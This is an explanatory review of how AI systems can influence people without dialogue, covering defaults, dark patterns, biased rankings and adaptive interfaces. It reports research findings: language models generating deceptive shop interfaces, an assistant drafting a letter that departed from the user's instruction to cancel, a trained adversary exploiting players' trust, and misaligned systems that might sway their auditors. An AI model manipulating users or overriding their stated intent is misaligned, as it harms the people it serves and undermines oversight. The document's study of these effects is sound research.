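# Non-conversational persuasion by AI systems and its place in risk assessment

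## What non-conversational persuasion is and how its effects are measured

Non-conversational persuasion is deliberate or optimised influence on a person's beliefs or behaviour without a back-and-forth exchange with that person. For example, a food-delivery app opens on a list of forty restaurants, and a customer orders from one of the first three. If the list had been in a different order, the customer might well have chosen a different restaurant, even though nobody gave them a reason to prefer one to another.

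Conversational persuasion, by contrast, is influence through a dialogue in which the system responds to what the person says. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) points out that most evaluations of AI persuasion have studied text-based dialogue. These evaluations provide little evidence about lists, default settings, payments or synthetic voices, which AI systems can also control.

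### Basic terms

Two papers, written mainly at the AI company Google DeepMind, supply most of the vocabulary. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, start from influence, the widest term, and divide it into persuasion, coercion and exploitation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, refine part of that scheme so that they can test for manipulation. Between them, the two papers define the main terms roughly as follows:

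- Persuasion is influence on a belief or action that the person could, at least in theory, resist. It includes both honest argument and trickery.
- Rational persuasion works through relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence. It succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny.
- Manipulation gets round or weakens a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information.
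- Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief.
- Coercion forcibly narrows a person's options, for example by threat.
- Exploitation takes unfair advantage of a person's circumstances.
- Nudging alters the choice architecture, meaning the way options appear to a person, including their order, their defaults and the effort each one takes.

A related term from interface design is "dark pattern", which means a design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make, usually for the designer's gain.

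Both papers separate the harm done by the process of persuasion from the harm done by its outcome. Manipulation damages a person's autonomy even when the result is good, while rational persuasion respects autonomy but can still lead to harm. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, someone accepts good reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal but does not know that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

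Propensity measures how often a system attempts a given kind of influence, and efficacy measures how much the attempt changes beliefs or behaviour compared with a control condition. Akbulut and colleagues found that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy, so counting manipulative sentences cannot replace testing their effect on people.

Researchers disagree about where to draw several of these lines, including how to define "persuasion". Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, reserve the word for influence through reasons that a person can evaluate. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, prefer the broad sense. They expect that a person or system told to change someone's mind will mix rational and manipulative tactics, and they doubt that there is always a clear line between the two.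 For example, a speaker who selects only the true facts that favour one side is hard to classify.

Another dispute is whether manipulation must be hidden. Susser and colleagues define it as hidden influence, which the target is unaware of and could not easily become aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as problem cases for that view, because they are almost impossible to miss, yet people ordinarily call them manipulative. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as trickery that induces a faulty belief, emotion or reason, and others define it as pressure that falls short of coercion.

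Nudges are the hardest cases to classify as manipulative or not. Susser and colleagues do not consider a nutrition label manipulative, since it helps people reflect. They think a cafeteria that puts healthier food at eye level plausibly is, because the arrangement works outside the customer's awareness. Defenders of nudges reply that some arrangement is unavoidable. A surgeon, for example, has to mention either the 90% survival rate or the 10% fatality rate first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. This defeats the argument from inevitability, but philosophers still disagree about which deliberate arrangements are wrong.

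These disputes matter in practice because a test's coverage depends on the definition it uses. El-Sayed and colleagues count defaults, framing and selective information as mechanisms of persuasion, under the heading "alteration of choice environment", and list threats as a manipulative strategy. Akbulut and colleagues treat nudging and coercion as related to manipulation but distinct from it. A test that closely follows this later wording can leave out default settings and threats, however strong their effects. Non-conversational persuasion is defined by the channel of influence, so it includes nudges, manipulation and coercion. It also includes payments, although authors disagree about whether a bribe counts as persuasion.

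### What each method changes

El-Sayed and colleagues group mechanisms of persuasion into psychological categories, such as trust and personalisation, and concentrate on text. Methods that may involve no text are easier to group by what they change.

| What changes | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The information a person sees | A feed shows ten stories on one side of a dispute and none on the other | The options and their costs |
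| The options | A form arrives with a box already ticked | The facts about each choice |
| The incentives | An account pays people to share a post | The evidence for the post's claims |
| Perception | A synthetic voice sounds like a relative | The real situation |
| The person's condition | An app keeps someone awake until their patience runs out | The content of the next message |

The rows differ in where an effect would show up. Selective information acts on beliefs, so a survey can detect its effect. Someone who leaves a box ticked may have no opinion about it, so a survey of attitudes could miss the change in their behaviour. Payments can likewise get someone to do something they still disagree with.

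The last row, the least familiar, covers tiredness, habit, loneliness and emotional dependence, all of which can make a person easier to influence later. The philosopher Michael Cholbi, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, suggests that people whose resistance to temptation has worn down may form intentions that do not reflect their considered values.

Real systems combine persuasion techniques. A shopping app can hide a cheaper product, preselect a subscription and add a countdown clock on the same screen, and an experiment that tests the whole screen would not show which of these influenced users' choices.

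### Hard cases

A rough test for cases that border on conversation is whether the effect would still occur if the system could send its message only once, with no possibility of a reply. If it would, the effect does not depend on dialogue.

If a chatbot offers a clerk £500 to approve an application, the bribe is non-conversational persuasion even though the offer arrives in a conversation. The money persuades the clerk, and a single text message with the same offer would probably work as well. Any haggling over the amount would be conversational persuasion.

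A biased search summary also counts as non-conversational persuasion. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on publicly debated health topics. Some pages carried an AI-generated summary that stressed either benefits or harms, and readers' attitudes moved towards the summary's side. Such a summary is non-conversational even when a real user types a query first, because the user is requesting information and the summary does not respond to any objection. The exchange becomes conversational once the user types a follow-up question and the system replies.

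Writing suggestions are harder to classify. An autocomplete tool reacts to each word, as in an exchange, but it continues the writer's sentence instead of replying. In one study, people wrote short essays on questions such as the death penalty with a biased tool of this kind running. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants moved almost half a point towards the tool's position on a five-point scale, including those who accepted none of its suggestions. The study's abstract, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, reports that the tool had more influence than the same suggestions shown as static text. Part of the effect therefore depends on interaction, so the one-message test gives a mixed result.

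The deciding factor is how the influence seems to work. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had filtered the ideas they met, which changed the information they saw. The finished text can also influence its readers. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* that AI-assisted text altered how readers saw its writers, and that AI writing persuaded readers more when it was more distortive. For those readers, the text was an ordinary one-way message.

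The one-message test does not work at all for a feed that generates each video for a single viewer. Responding to every pause, skip and replay is essential to such a feed, and over a week it may adapt to the viewer more closely than a chatbot would. But because the viewer makes no statements for the system to answer, the feed is non-conversational under the definition, at least until the viewer can tell it what to show.

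### Three sources of influence

Any of these methods can have one of three sources. The most familiar is misuse, where a person chooses a purpose and a target and uses an AI system to produce text or images, or to increase their volume.

An AI system may also pursue a goal that no user gave it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that systems with misaligned objectives could sway the people who audit them. Researchers disagree about whether such a system can intend anything. Jones and Bergen show how to describe its behaviour without settling that question. They explain that a language model may produce persuasive output because its training data contained examples, because training rewarded persuasion, or because the prompt included an instruction to persuade.

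The remaining source is a system optimised for engagement, without any intent to persuade. For example, if a video feed is optimised only for viewing time and angry clips hold attention, the feed will show more of them, which may shift viewers' opinions. Anna Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes a related risk in a talk, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*. In a month-long trial with 3,500 people, participants sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less. Gausen infers that training on short-term preferences could select features that please users at first and harm them later.

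Jones and Bergen, like many researchers, use two categories, misuse and misalignment. An engagement-driven feed would count as misalignment, since no user means any harm. It deserves a separate category because an evaluator who searches it for a plan to persuade will not find one. It also falls outside Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which requires intent. The definition of non-conversational persuasion therefore covers influence that is "deliberate or optimised".

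### How researchers measure an effect

The standard way to measure persuasion is a randomised trial. A computer randomly assigns participants to a treatment group, which is exposed to the persuasion method, or a control group, which is not. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them comes from the method or from luck. Suppose 1,000 people see a list that favours candidate A and another 1,000 see a neutral list. If 54% of the first group and 50% of the second choose A, the estimated effect is 4 percentage points. Comparing people who already visit a slanted website with people who avoid it would give much weaker evidence, because the two groups probably differed beforehand.

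Gausen calls such trials the gold standard for this subject. Influence depends on who the user is, how long the exposure lasts and where it happens, and automated tests of a model's output capture little of that. The choice of control also affects the result, since a method will look stronger when compared with a neutral page than with one that already leans the same way.

The difference between two percentages is measured in percentage points. If a pre-ticked box raises enrolment in a scheme from 40% to 50%, the effect is 10 percentage points, which is also a 25% increase. Attitude studies use the same unit for scales that run from 0 to 100. A rise in average agreement from 50 to 60 is 10 points, and it can come from small changes by everyone or large changes by a few people.

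Because studies use different scales, reviewers often convert results into standardised effect sizes. The commonest is Cohen's d:

d = (average in the treatment group − average in the control group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread. A 5-point shift with a standard deviation of 20 gives d = 0.25. With a standard deviation of 10, the same shift gives d = 0.5, so a larger d can reflect a more uniform group rather than a stronger method. In the trial by Xu and colleagues, summaries that stressed benefits moved attitudes by 0.375 scale points, or d = 0.25. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size puts about 60% of the treatment group above the control group's average, compared with 50% if the summaries had no effect.

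Persistence is the share of an effect that remains after a given time. If a message moves attitudes by 10 points on the day people see it, and the treatment group is still 4 points above the control group a month later, 40% of the effect has persisted. The measure suits beliefs better than actions, since a person may forget an advertisement within a week but still be paying for the subscription they bought because of it.

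Publication bias is the tendency for studies with large or positive results to be published more often, which inflates the average published effect. For example, if ten teams test a method whose true effect is 2 points, chance might produce results of −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which average 2. If journals publish only the three largest results, a reader who checks every published paper will still find an average of 5, two and a half times the true effect.

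Selective reporting is a problem in psychology, which supplies much of the older evidence on influence. In a review summarised in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups*, Gandhi and colleagues put the median published effect at a correlation of 0.13 to 0.19 and argue that the corrected figure may be no larger than 0.10. For two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.10 corresponds to a d of about 0.2. Preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, makes it harder to report only the favourable results.

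### Conversational results as a yardstick

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI and political opinion, run by AISI and several universities. In these experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. A chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41%) more than a 200-word message written by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the advantage was 3.60 points (52%). These figures imply that the static message alone moved opinions about 7 points, roughly two-thirds as much as the conversation.

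In those experiments, supplying facts increased persuasion more than psychological techniques did. Models instructed to supply information were 27% more persuasive than models given a basic instruction to persuade, while personalisation never added more than one point. The changes that raised persuasion also lowered accuracy. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* cautions that this is not evidence that false claims are more persuasive, since a model that makes more claims may run out of reliable ones.

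The 2026 study compared AI with skilled humans in four preregistered experiments. It measured each persuader's effect on political attitudes against a neutral chat on a non-political topic. Randomly chosen members of the public shifted attitudes by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters by 8.3, and debaters who had trained against the AI by 9.7. The AI systems shifted attitudes by about 13 points. The AI's advantage appears to come from volume. The systems averaged 294 words per reply with almost no delay, and when Hackenburg and colleagues held them to human length and speed, they only tied with the debaters who had trained against the AI.

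The AI's advantage extended to charitable donations. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus, and the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. The 14-pence difference is closer than either figure to what risk assessors call uplift, the extra harm an AI system makes possible beyond what existing tools allow.

Most of the change in attitudes faded. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared by the follow-up about four and a half months later.

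All these figures come from people who had agreed to take part, and in the first 2026 experiment the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. AISI is unsure how often people would choose such conversations outside a study. A system's total effect therefore depends heavily on its access, meaning the channels, data, money and permissions through which it can reach and affect people. For example, a chat that reaches 100,000 people and changes the decisions of 10 in every 100 would change 10,000 decisions, while a default setting that changes the decisions of 1 in every 100 people on a service with 10 million users would change 100,000.

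## Defaults, nudges and deceptive interface design

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, such as a box that arrives ticked or a subscription that renews itself. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) cites a comparison of organ donation rules across Europe. Countries that register people as donors unless they object had registration rates nearly 60 percentage points higher than countries where people have to sign up. Few forms of influence are associated with differences this large. However, the rules were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the countries may explain part of the gap, and higher registration does not necessarily mean more donations.

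### Why presentation changes choices

Defaults seem to work through inertia, implied recommendation and limited attention. Changing a setting takes some effort, even if only a click, and people put it off. A default can also look like advice. A new employee who finds a 5% pension contribution already filled in may assume that the employer considers 5% sensible. And some people never notice that they have a choice. Mertens and colleagues explain that people tend to base decisions on the information directly in front of them and ignore whatever seems too complex.

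These explanations lead to different predictions. If inertia is responsible, a one-click switch should weaken the default. If people are following an implied recommendation, the default should lose its effect when they distrust whoever set it. If they simply overlooked the choice, pointing it out should be enough to remove the effect.

Order also works partly through attention, since people look most at the top of a list. Friction is the effort an option takes, in clicks, forms, phone calls or waiting time. Some researchers call it "sludge" when it stands between people and something they want. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* cites a review of healthy-eating studies in which making healthy food easier to reach had a larger effect than nutrition labels or attractive graphics.

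Framing changes how an option is described without changing the option itself, as when a surgeon gives a survival rate instead of the matching death rate. Comparisons with other people can also influence behaviour. Mertens and colleagues describe a trial with more than 600,000 US households, some of which regularly received a letter comparing their energy use with that of similar neighbours. The letters cut consumption by an average of 2%, about as much as a short-term price rise of 11% to 20% would have.

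The 2026 review *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that people are about as susceptible to a nudge when they deliberate as when they decide automatically, and that telling them about the nudge makes no difference. Their susceptibility does depend on whether they already wanted the option. According to the review, the standard theory that nudges act on fast, automatic thinking and bypass deliberation has not held up well. Disclosure may therefore protect people less than one would hope. The findings also create a difficulty for definitions of manipulation that require hidden influence, because a default can work just as well when people know about it.

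### The dispute over effect size

In the best-known review of nudges, Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects from 212 publications, with more than two million participants. The average effect was d = 0.43, after a data correction lowered it from 0.45. If scores follow a bell curve, this means about two-thirds of the treatment group scored above the control group's average. Effects varied widely, and they expected about 15% of interventions to backfire.

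Mertens and colleagues also found that small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones. This pattern is typical of publication bias, because a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, and significant results are more likely to be published. They judged the bias to be moderate and kept 0.43 as their main result.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) considered the bias severe. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, they reanalysed the same data by combining many models of publication bias, giving more weight to those that predict the data best. The average fell to 0.04. The table shows their results for each type of nudge, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. Given the models, each interval has a 95% chance of containing the true average.

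| Type of nudge | Average d before correction | After correction | After correction, using only the most precise result from each study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.24) |
| Information, such as labels and social comparisons | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |
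| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.12) |

For all nudges together, the corrected data fit an average effect of zero and an average above zero about equally well, so "no evidence for nudging" in the reanalysis's title does not mean evidence that nudging fails. The result for structure nudges, the group that includes defaults, is also undecided. For information and assistance nudges, however, the data favour an average effect of zero. Maier and colleagues add that effects vary in almost every category, which implies that some nudges may work even where the average effect is zero.

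Other corrections support the same conclusion. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three to the same data and obtained average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They named defaults as one of the few exceptions to the claim in their title. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reached a similar conclusion about climate interventions that offer no incentives.

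Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticises the corrections for publication bias, pointing out that 91% of the observed effects are positive even though the models are centred on zero. The models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If the centre is near zero, about half the true effects must be negative, and on that assumption researchers must have found those negative effects but never published them. The data fit another explanation equally well, in which most nudges have small positive effects, a few have large ones, and hardly any are negative. The choice between the two explanations depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

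Replication Index used a method without that assumption and estimated an average of d = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.60) for positive results, meaning nudges that moved people in the expected direction. Leaving out the negative results raises the estimate, so it is a useful check but cannot replace an average for all nudges.

A single average effect size may not mean much. The most extreme result Replication Index examined was d = 3.08, from a cafeteria that served larger portions on some days. Customers who finished the main dish all received the same maximum score, which left little spread between individuals and inflated d. For total calories in the same meal, d was about 0.80. Larger portions did make people eat more, but it is debatable whether portion size belongs in the same average as a reminder letter.

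### Academic trials and government trials

Researchers can also avoid publication bias by studying trials that were not selected for their results. For *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained records of every trial run by two large US nudge units, which are teams that apply behavioural science to government services. They analysed 126 trials with 23 million people and compared them with nudge trials in academic journals.

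In the academic trials, the average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points, a 33.4% increase over the control group. In the government trials it raised take-up by 1.4 points, or 8.0%. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the difference.

Small samples and selective publication can inflate the effects reported in academic trials of nudges. In an earlier version of their paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) reported a median of 484 people per treatment group in academic trials and 10,006 in government ones. With 484 people, a trial can reliably detect an effect of about 6.3 percentage points. If the true effect is much smaller, most trials that reach significance will be ones in which chance inflated the result. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that academic trials with no significant result had about a one in ten chance of being published.

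Most of the remaining difference came from the nudges themselves. Academic researchers more often met people in person or redesigned the choice, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails. The two reviews also covered different research. Mertens and colleagues excluded trials that combined several techniques, and noted that only 7% of the studies analysed by DellaVigna and Linos met their inclusion criteria.

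The government figure excludes changes to defaults, because institutional constraints largely prevented the nudge units from making them and DellaVigna and Linos left out the one trial that did. The 1.4-point figure therefore covers reminders, simpler wording and social comparisons in official messages. It is a reasonable starting point for an AI system that sends reminder emails, but a poor guide to one that controls a website's settings. For defaults, Mertens and colleagues found an average d of 0.62, and an earlier review that they cite found 0.68. Neither average is corrected for publication bias, so both are probably too high, though defaults still look stronger than most other nudges.

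### Dark patterns

Nudge researchers usually try to help people do something that benefits them or society, whereas designers of dark patterns have no such aim and can put several obstacles in a row. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested the effect of such obstacles in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021) by offering survey participants a data protection and identity theft plan. According to University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed that their own money was at stake, although the researchers charged them nothing and told them the truth afterwards.

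The control group saw a plain choice between accepting and declining. In the mild version, the screen recommended acceptance and refusing took extra steps. The aggressive version added further screens that slowed down anyone who kept refusing. Strahilevitz (2022) presented the acceptance rates to California's privacy regulator:

| Version | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusals |
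|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 37% |

The mild design raised acceptance by 15 percentage points and the aggressive one by 31. The aggressive design also drove some people to quit the survey, and leaving them out makes it look more effective than it was. The last column includes them, and the effect is still 26 points, many times larger than that of the average government nudge.

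The effect of dark patterns may not always be this large. The experiment tested one unfamiliar product in a single session, and survey participants may have more reason to click through to the end than a shopper who can close the page. The low acceptance rate in the control group also left ample room for an increase. But the experiment assigned participants randomly and measured their behaviour, so it is good evidence that interface design alone can lead people to accept something most of them would otherwise refuse. Less educated participants were significantly more susceptible. Other researchers have not found that education predicts whether people can spot a dark pattern, so it is unclear how far this difference generalises.

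A case against Amazon shows how many people one interface can reach. The US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of enrolling people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and of making it hard to cancel. Without admitting wrongdoing, Amazon agreed in September 2025 to settle for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. Even a modest effect would matter at that scale. But the settlement figures don't show how many customers would have subscribed, or stayed subscribed, under a plainer design, because there was no control group.

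### Interfaces written by language models

Language models now write much of the code for web pages, and they have learned from a web full of dark patterns. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, asked four models to generate 15 common parts of an online shop, such as a shopping cart, a banner with deals and a membership cancellation page. Four interaction designers checked all 1,080 results and found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of them, and two or more in 30.6%. The most common problem was interface interference, which means steering people towards an option, for example by using colour or hiding essential information.

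None of the prompts asked for deception. Listing ordinary business goals in the prompt, such as higher sales and fewer abandoned carts, raised the share of deceptive components by 15.8 percentage points compared with a neutral prompt that mentioned nobody's interests. Listing principles of user-centred design lowered it by only 5.8 points. These figures imply a rate of about 52% with the neutral prompt, 68% with the business prompt and 47% with the user-centred one.

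In a second experiment with 216 components, Chen and colleagues tested prompts meant to reduce deceptive designs. Adding human values to the system prompt worked better than focusing on usability or explicitly telling the model to avoid such designs. Chen and colleagues also describe a smaller study by Krauß and colleagues, in which 20 people used ChatGPT to build shop pages. Every page contained at least one dark pattern, and ChatGPT did not warn about any of them.

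These results measure propensity, not efficacy, because no customers used the pages. Some of the designs may simply be omissions. One cart had no way to remove an item, but a model asked for a quick piece of code may just have left the button out. A real shopper would be unable to remove the item either way, though the remedy might differ. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may have different rates.

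Automated checks could catch some deceptive designs before a page goes live. The detector in *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (2026) checks for unusually prominent buttons, tasks that take too many clicks, and close buttons that are faint or off the screen. Asking a language model to clean up a page is less reliable. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o removed the code behind possible dark patterns in 45% of cases and sometimes added new dark patterns.

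AI assistants can also set a default by drafting something for the user to send. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reports an experiment with 360 people on drafts that depart from the user's instruction. In one condition, the instruction was to cancel, but the assistant drafted a letter asking for a suspension. Three-quarters of participants sent it. Of those, 11 said at the end that they had still wanted to cancel, so the draft clearly defeated their intention. The others may have changed their minds, overlooked the difference or decided that a suspension was good enough. When the assistant resisted openly instead, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent followed the instruction.

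### Designs that adapt to each user

A website can show each visitor a different layout and change it after every click, whereas a cafeteria has one layout for everybody until somebody moves the trays. The legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" in 2017 for this kind of personalised, continually updated choice architecture. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) summarises the idea as fitting a digital environment to one user's particular ways of thinking. The paper also draws on the philosopher Daniel Susser's 2019 work on adaptive choice architectures. Detailed profiles make it possible to build an individual environment that a person cannot easily notice or contest.

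The system shows a user one version of a page, records what the user does, updates its prediction of how that user will respond, and uses that prediction to choose the next version. Suppose a subscription service rewards its system only for keeping customers. The system might learn that some people stay if they see a discount, and that others give up on cancelling if the cancellation page has one more step. It could then show each group the version that keeps them subscribed, creating a dark pattern that nobody planned.

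Adaptation might add a lot because the effects of nudges vary so much. For example, a message might raise sign-ups by 10 percentage points among half of all users and lower them by 10 among the other half. Its average effect would be zero, so a trial that measured only the average would find no benefit. A system that could tell the two halves apart would show the message only to the first and gain 5 points overall. This example assumes that effects vary between people, but the variation in the nudge reviews is between studies. Much of it may come from differences in products, settings and outcome measures, which a system cannot exploit by profiling users.

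There is still little direct evidence of how much adaptation adds. Yeung and Susser made conceptual arguments and did not measure an effect. Personalisation added little in the conversational experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but those systems adjusted arguments and did not redesign a person's options after each choice. Adaptation does make auditing harder, because an inspector who opens a page sees only the version meant for the inspector. An audit would need records of what other users saw and of the goal the system was pursuing.

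### A system trained to steer choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested a system that learned to steer people's choices without using arguments. They first trained a neural network on records of people playing a simple game, so that it could predict each player's next choice. They then trained a second system, the adversary, against this network until it could push the network's choices in a chosen direction, and only then tested it on people. Training the adversary directly on people would have been far too slow, and the records of ordinary play were enough.

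In the main game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face when they won a cent. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, but it could decide when each reward was available. It tended to offer rewards on its preferred square when the player was likely to choose that square, and to use up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that one. The 157 players chose the adversary's preferred square 70% of the time.

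Dezfouli and colleagues compared this with the 50% that equal rewards would suggest, which is a reasonable benchmark but an assumption rather than the result of a control group. How accurately the model imitated human players also mattered. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm instead reached only 58% when run in simulation against the model of human players.

They built adversaries for two other games. In a test of self-control, players had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one. By changing only the timing of the rare symbols, the adversary raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 over 350 rounds. It had no information about individual players and used the same strategy for everyone.

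In the third game, which was about trust, a player could invest money with the adversary, the experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings made generous repayments at first, then cut them sharply once the player trusted it. It earned significantly more than a version that repaid at random. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another version to aim for equal earnings, and it narrowed the gap between its earnings and the player's, so the same method can also serve a cooperative purpose.

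A laboratory game of this kind shows that a system can learn from behavioural records how to influence people, and can do it using only the timing of rewards or events. Commercial platforms have much larger records and can interact with the same person for years. But the result generalises only partly, because the players had no reason to prefer one square to the other and earned 40 cents plus small bonuses. People choosing a bank, a medicine or a candidate usually have existing preferences, other sources of information and more reason to be careful. The adversary also controlled all the feedback in the game, which few real systems do.

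Performance fell even within the laboratory, from 76% against the imitation player to 70% against real people. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that the imitation may predict poorly in situations missing from its training data, and an adversary tends to push people into such situations. They also did not compare an adaptive adversary with a fixed one in the same game, so the experiments cannot show how much the adversary gained by responding to each player. To measure that gain in a real interface, researchers would need to randomly assign users to a fixed or an adaptive design with the same goal.

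## Choosing and ranking what people see

Search engines and social media feeds have far more material than anyone could read, so their software chooses what to show and in what order. These choices can change opinions without anybody making an argument. Suppose a resident looks up a proposed bypass, and every result on the first page comes from its supporters. Each result may be accurate, but the resident gets a one-sided picture and no sign that opponents have published anything.

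### Why position matters

*Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (2025) summarises studies of eye movements and clicks in which the top search result got most of the attention and interest fell rapidly after that. Few people go beyond the six or seven results that fit on a desktop screen. The advertising company Chitika analysed about 300 million clicks and found that the first result took 32.5% of them and the second took 17.6%. The last result on the first page drew 140% more clicks than the first result on the second page, although the two are next to each other in the ranking.

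People also tend to read a high rank as a sign of quality. In eye-tracking studies, they focused on the top results even when lower ones were more relevant. This trust is usually reasonable, because search engines are designed to put useful pages first, but a page can also gain credibility from its position alone.

Omissions are harder to notice than bad arguments because a reader has no reason to think about a page that never appeared. A low rank in a long list has almost the same effect, since hardly anyone reads that far.

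### Experiments with search rankings

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published the best-known experiments on biased rankings in 2015. They recruited 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India and gave them up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine. The US experiments used the 2010 Australian election, because few Americans had an opinion about it. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, spread over five pages of results, and only the order differed. One group saw pages favouring Julia Gillard first, another saw pages favouring Tony Abbott first, and a control group saw a mixed order. Before and after searching, participants said how they would vote.

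Epstein and Robertson reported the relative increase in the number of people choosing the favoured candidate:

(number after the search − number before) ÷ number before

In the national US experiment, the number rose from 701 to 961 out of 1,400 people, an increase of 37% but only 19 percentage points. The last column of the table converts the other results in the same way.

| Participants | Relative increase | Increase in percentage points |
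|---|---|---|
| San Diego, three experiments with 102 people each | 48%, 63% and 37% | 22, 28 and 16 |
| US adults online, 2,100 people | 37% | 19 |
| Indian voters during the 2014 election, 2,150 people | 11% | 4 |

The effect was much smaller in India, at 10.6%, where people knew the candidates well and a real campaign was under way. Epstein and Robertson still suggested that a relative shift of at least 20% would be fairly easy to achieve in real elections. The result for India came close to that, at 19.8%, only when they left out people who had moved away from the favoured candidate. They argued that a search company could avoid showing biased results to such people, but they did not test whether anyone could identify them in advance, so 10.6% is the better estimate.

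Few participants noticed the bias. In India, 99.5% gave no sign of noticing, but the researchers asked only whether anything had bothered them, so they probably missed some who had noticed. As with defaults, awareness of the influence did not seem to protect people from it. In the national US experiment, the 120 people who noticed the bias shifted at least as much as everyone else.

Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, used the same method for topics other than elections, such as fracking and the dangers of AI. They tested 1,137 US residents without strong opinions. The number who chose the favoured view rose by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% in the three experiments, even though 38.2% of participants in the first noticed the bias. These results are useful support for the earlier findings, but they come from the same laboratory.

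An independent, preregistered test gave a different result. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) showed 364 people ten search results on a debated topic, such as whether zoos should exist. Five results supported each side, and the researchers varied how far one side dominated the top of the list. After the search, 70% of participants had changed their attitude by at least one point on a seven-point scale, but the order of the results did not significantly affect the size of the change. Draws and colleagues suggest that biased rankings work through exposure, meaning that people adopt the view that dominates what they read rather than giving extra weight to a page because it came first.

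The two sets of results are compatible. Epstein and Robertson spread 30 results over five pages, so anyone who stopped after the first page had read mostly one side. Participants in the later test saw a single balanced page and spread their clicks more evenly than ordinary searchers do. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) also suggests that the effect depends on what people read, since a ranking's bias predicted changes of opinion only when people clicked through to the articles.

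However, the test by Draws and colleagues does not rule out that ranking order affects opinions. Their main measure was how much each person's opinion shifted, regardless of direction, so it could miss a ranking that changed the direction of these shifts without making them larger. The sample was also too small to detect a weak effect reliably.

Epstein has drawn much stronger conclusions about real elections, writing in ProMarket that Google has probably been deciding more than a quarter of the world's national elections. The experiments cannot support this, because they measured the effect of biased rankings, not whether Google's rankings are biased. Google denies making any ranking changes specific to elections or candidates, according to Communications of the ACM.

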